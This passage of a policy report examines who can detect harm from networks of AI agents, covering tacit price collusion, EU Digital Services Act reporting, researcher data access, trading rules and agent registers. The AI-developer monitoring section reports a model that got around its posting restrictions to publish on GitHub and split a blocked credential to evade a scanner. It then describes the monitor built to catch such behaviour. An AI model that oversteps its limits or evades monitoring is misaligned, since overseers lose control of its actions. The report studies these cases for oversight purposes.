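A regulator could publish the limit on harm, such as how far prices may stay above the competitive level, and keep the details of its screening tests confidential. Keeping the limit secret too would be unfair, because sellers can't comply with a limit they don't know. Confidentiality protects the tests only if the people who run them aren't also responsible for the operator's profits.

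## Who can observe a whole network of agents

People who don't depend on an operator's profits can test its agents only if they can get the data, and in most networks several organisations each hold part of it. An operator has records of its own agents, while a marketplace or social media platform has records of everyone who uses it. A model developer handles the text that many customers' agents send and receive, and an exchange has the orders traders place on it. Supervisors, such as competition authorities and financial regulators, start with much less data but can demand a lot of what these organisations hold.

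### Who knows what about one high price

Suppose two sellers on a marketplace both charge 1.92 in the logit market, where a unit costs them 1.00 and the competitive price is about 1.47. Their pricing agents run on models from different developers. Each agent keeps its price high because it predicts that a cut would start a price war.

| Organisation | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller | Its own costs, sales and agent's reasoning, and the rival's price | The rival's costs and reasoning |
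| Marketplace | Both sellers' prices and sales | Costs and reasoning |
| Each developer | One agent's instructions, incoming data and reasoning | The other agent's reasoning |
| Competition authority | Public prices, and whatever else it demands | A reason to investigate this market |

The marketplace comes closest to knowing the effect on buyers, but it can't tell whether a price of 1.92 is too high, because competing sellers with a cost of 1.53 would charge the same. Each developer could read why one agent holds its price, but that is only half of the strategy. If both agents ran on the same developer's model, that developer would have both halves, and perhaps the sellers' costs too. But their reasoning would be in two separate accounts among thousands, and the developer would have no indication that these two customers compete. To find both the strategy and its effect, someone has to combine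 the sellers' costs, the marketplace's sales figures and the agents' reasoning.

An exchange is in much the same position as the marketplace. It has a record of every order that traders place on it, but a fund's agent can sell on several exchanges at once, and none of them knows why the agent is selling.

Some agents may leave even less evidence to combine. PYMNTS summarises an article on agents that bargain with each other privately, for example over the last seat on a flight. Such bargaining could lead to cartel-like outcomes without leaving any record, whereas sellers' pricing programs leave public prices that an authority can audit.

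### What AI developers monitor

A developer whose model runs thousands of customers' agents is well placed to notice that they behave alike. However, the monitoring that OpenAI has described looks for misbehaviour within a single session. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes incidents from the company's trial of a model that can work alone for long periods. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In another, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

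OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, but it gives no percentages or false-positive rate.

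A monitor that follows individual sessions would not have connected the agent behind the GitHub post with another developer's agent that it influenced. The post described a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI soon closed it, but other participants in the same public contest had already copied the method, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the task. The effect was harmless in this case.

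In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems, according to an interview quoted on the blog thezvi.

Aggregate usage studies cover many customers. A public note by yuqianfu describes how Anthropic's tools sort many sessions into groups, summarise each group and pass the results to automated tests and human reviewers. One of these tools, Clio, could in principle find a thousand pricing agents with similar instructions. It would not show whether buyers were paying more, because the sales happen outside the conversations.

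Developers also publish *system cards*, reports that accompany new models and mostly describe tests run before release. Test scores and conversation counts are not environment indicators, and OpenAI's account of its monitoring doesn't include any such indicator.

Most of these descriptions also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI chose which situations to replay and reports no outside check of the result. Outsiders have examined particular incidents, as METR did with the 1,200 test agents that used an unapproved message board. Such an investigation can reveal a failure, but not how well monitoring works the rest of the time.

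### What the largest platforms must report in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. About 25 services qualify, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes from a conference talk. They include ChatGPT, which counts as a search engine because the law has no category for AI services.

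Each company assesses its own risks. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the reports don't show whether companies keep users safe. TikTok, for example, said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether it had labelled every AI-generated video.

Meta's figures on scam advertising have the same weakness. The company says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. If those were 95% of all scam ads, about 8 million got through, but if they were only half, another 159 million did. Meta could estimate the number that got through by regularly checking a random sample of ads.

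In December 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, reached a preliminary finding that Meta had not done enough about scam ads. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had named them as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that the risk had stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the finding.

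A month earlier, the Commission had challenged a recommender directly, objecting in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it they receive, even if it concerns sadness or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok's own assessments had identified some of these problems, but investigators found that the company had not analysed them properly. Officials told journalists that they knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere.

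According to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission suggests that TikTok could stop using viewing time as the proxy metric for choosing videos, rely more on what users say they want, and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok can still contest the finding.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it has seldom imposed a fine. By December 2026 it had made 20 preliminary findings and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined the online marketplaces AliExpress and Temu €550 million and €200 million, and X €120 million. Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than penalties for their own sake.

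Temu was fined for an inadequate risk assessment, as Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains. This matters for detection because it means a company can break the law by failing to look for harm properly.

The audits provide some independent scrutiny, although the companies pay for them. For example, the pornography site Pornhub refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row.

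A single company's assessment can still miss what several services do together, as a single company's experiment did in the example of the five video apps.

### What outside researchers can obtain

Researchers could compare services, but their access to data shrank for several years. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

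The EU's Digital Services Act created two ways for researchers to get data from platforms. Since 2023, platforms have had to give qualified researchers access to publicly visible data, such as posts. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for internal data, which could include what a recommender showed to whom.

A platform can obstruct access even to public data, as X did. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports from the Commission's decision to fine X that the company accepted only 4.7% of requests. The access it did offer matched a commercial package that cost at least $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). The Commission's reasoning set clearer limits for all platforms. The German-language article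 *Digital Services Act* explains that taking more than two months over a request counts as undue delay, and that qualified researchers may collect public data automatically without permission.

In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the research group Democracy Reporting International access to its data ahead of Hungary's elections. In July the European Commission accepted X's promise to give researchers free access and decide on their applications faster. But *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) notes that the details remain unclear and that researchers will have to test the promise by applying.

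Researchers' access to platforms' internal data has barely begun. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The Irish regulator had not yet ordered any of them to hand over data when the law firm Matheson published *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. According to Tech Policy Press, researchers and regulators have little chance to verify a platform's objection to a request, partly because platforms don't have to list all the data they hold.

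Getting data is harder when researchers study a network, because they need it from several companies. If each of five requests had an independent 50% chance of success, all five would succeed about 3% of the time.

### Rules for trading and pricing programs

Financial regulators can already see more of the networks they oversee. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, took effect in 2018. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulator, test their programs, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading, and their members must mark the orders that algorithms generate and identify the algorithm behind each one.

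Monoculture is still hard to spot under these rules. Each firm tests its own programs and assigns its own identifying codes. If ten firms use the same supplier's software, it can appear in the records under ten different codes, with no requirement to record the underlying AI model. A regulator concerned about the herding that the Bank of England has warned of would have to ask the firms.

Rules for pricing programs are newer and mostly prohibit certain conduct. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* reviews US state laws as of September 2026. Since January 2026, California has banned using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers any method, used by two or more parties, that influences prices using competitors' data. The law also bans coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. According to a legal commentary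 on Mondaq, the law may not prohibit much more than earlier law did, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

Connecticut has banned software that uses competitors' non-public data to advise landlords on rents. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). New York also has a law on rent-setting software, and New Jersey's takes effect in July 2027. Courts have also considered it important whether a program used competitors' information, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

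These laws fit cases like RealPage but are of little use against the two sellers in the example, whose agents share no data and have made no agreement.

New York also requires businesses to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Outsiders can count these notices, but businesses don't have to give one when a price responds only to rivals.

### Government guidance on agents

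Under criterion AGT.8.1 of the Australian Government's technical standard, government agencies must continuously monitor each AI agent and how it interacts with its environment. Suggested checks include what actions agents take, how they interact with each other, and whether they stay within their permissions. Criterion AGT.8.2 recommends a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running and what risks and costs they create.

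An agency could follow all these suggestions without measuring any effect on the public. The standard mentions changes in the environment, but only in constraints and authorisations, not in prices or people's behaviour. It also applies only to government agencies, so it doesn't cover most recommendation, pricing and trading agents.

In the UK, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) recognises that harm from a whole network is difficult to detect and trace. Its definition of an agent includes recommenders as well as LLM agents. According to the paper, existing laws still apply and organisations remain responsible for what their agents do.

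The paper is meant to encourage discussion, not to set policy. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say it covers risks well but offers few remedies. They also see a tension between its confidence in existing rules and the new kinds of harm it describes. Singapore's January 2026 guidance on agents has a similar gap. BISI's *Agentic AI* says the guidance leaves open what to do about systemic risks that extend beyond one organisation.

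### Combining data without causing new harm

Competing sellers could break competition law by pooling their records to check whether their agents are colluding, because they would be sharing costs and pricing plans. An authority or independent auditor could collect the records instead, provided it didn't show one seller's records to another.

Secure aggregation lets trading platforms report a combined total without revealing their own figures. These totals can show that agents are selling together, but not whether a particular seller's price is too high, because that depends on the seller's own costs and sales.

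Privacy law also limits what a monitor can observe. According to the DRCF paper, UK organisations may use only the personal data they need for a specific purpose. An open-ended search for unknown effects is hard to reconcile with this rule. A narrower question, such as whether late-night use has risen, needs less data. A monitor could often answer it from a random sample of users, without names or messages.

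### Tracing agents to their operators

Even complete records are of limited use if nobody knows who runs each agent. On one day in the Ethereum auctions, 40 bidder names belonged to only 23 known operators. Similarly, the Commission found that Temu penalises individual stores rather than the traders behind them, so a trader who loses one store can keep selling through others.

An *agent identifier* is a code that an agent attaches to its actions. A *register* would link the code to the agent's operator, and perhaps to its model and software supplier. Several organisations that responded to the DRCF's consultation supported "Know Your Agent" systems, which would verify an agent's identity, intent and permissions.

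Suppose a marketplace has 200 products with two sellers each. Margins average 20% on 150 products and 26% on the other 50, so the overall average is 21.5%. If identifiers showed that both sellers used the same pricing model on exactly those 50 products, the marketplace could investigate them first. It would still have to check whether those products had higher margins for another reason.

Operators could evade such a system by registering one agent and running another, or by opening new accounts. Publicly labeling agents by model might even help them coordinate, since prices in Lee's experiments depended heavily on which models competed. Giving model names only to the marketplace and its supervisor would be safer.

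*Incident reports*, in which operators describe failures to an authority, would help with events that people notice, such as a crash or an agent that escapes its restrictions. They would probably miss a margin that rises slowly over two years, because no single day's change would look like an incident. But if several operators each report a minor problem in the same week, the authority could find a connection that no operator could see alone.

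A common objection to these proposals is that they would cost too much. Companies told the DRCF that monitoring every step of many agents' decisions would be difficult, and suggested concentrating on outputs and outcomes. Environment indicators would fit that approach, but investigators would still need some records of what the agents did to find out what caused a change. Limiting registration to agents that set many prices or manage large sums would exempt most small operators.

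The other main objection is surveillance. A register that covered people's shopping agents could reveal what those people buy and whom they deal with. US financial regulators faced this problem when, after the Flash Crash, they required a shared record of orders across the country's share and options markets, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Critics objected to its cost and to the government collecting data on individual investors. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring brokers to report investors' names, addresses and years of birth to the audit trail. The trail excludes futures, the market where the crash began.

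A register could intrude less by covering only businesses' agents, or by using codes that an authority can link to a person only with a court's approval. The DRCF paper also mentions possible "transparency agents", programs that would record transactions between other agents. These would need the same safeguards, because their records could reveal just as much.

### Who would pay to look

Neither seller in the pricing example would pay for an investigation or complain about the other, because both of them gain.

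The marketplace's incentive to look for inflated prices depends on how it charges sellers. Moving from the competitive price to the joint-maximum price cuts sales by about 23% but raises total revenue by about 1%. Assuming its fees don't affect prices, a marketplace that takes a percentage of revenue earns slightly more at the higher price, while one that charges a fixed fee per sale loses almost a quarter of its income and so has a much stronger incentive to look.

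Buyers as a group lose the most, but each loses little. If prices are in pounds and there are a million potential buyers, they lose about £390,000 per round, or 39p each. Lawyers can combine such claims, as they did for renters in the RealPage case, but they need some evidence of harm before they start.

Fines give operators a reason to look for harm only if the fines are large and likely enough. Suppose a harmful strategy earns a platform an extra 1% of its turnover each year for four years. If the maximum fine is 6% of annual turnover and there are no other consequences, the strategy is profitable on average unless the chance of receiving the full fine is above two thirds. Penalties for failing to look for harm, like Temu's, can help because the authority doesn't have to prove how much harm the strategy caused.

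Public authorities are therefore the most likely to pay for investigations that no company wants. They can recover the cost from the industry, as the Commission does by charging the largest platforms an annual fee for supervision under the DSA. A similar charge on large marketplaces could fund investigations of randomly chosen markets.
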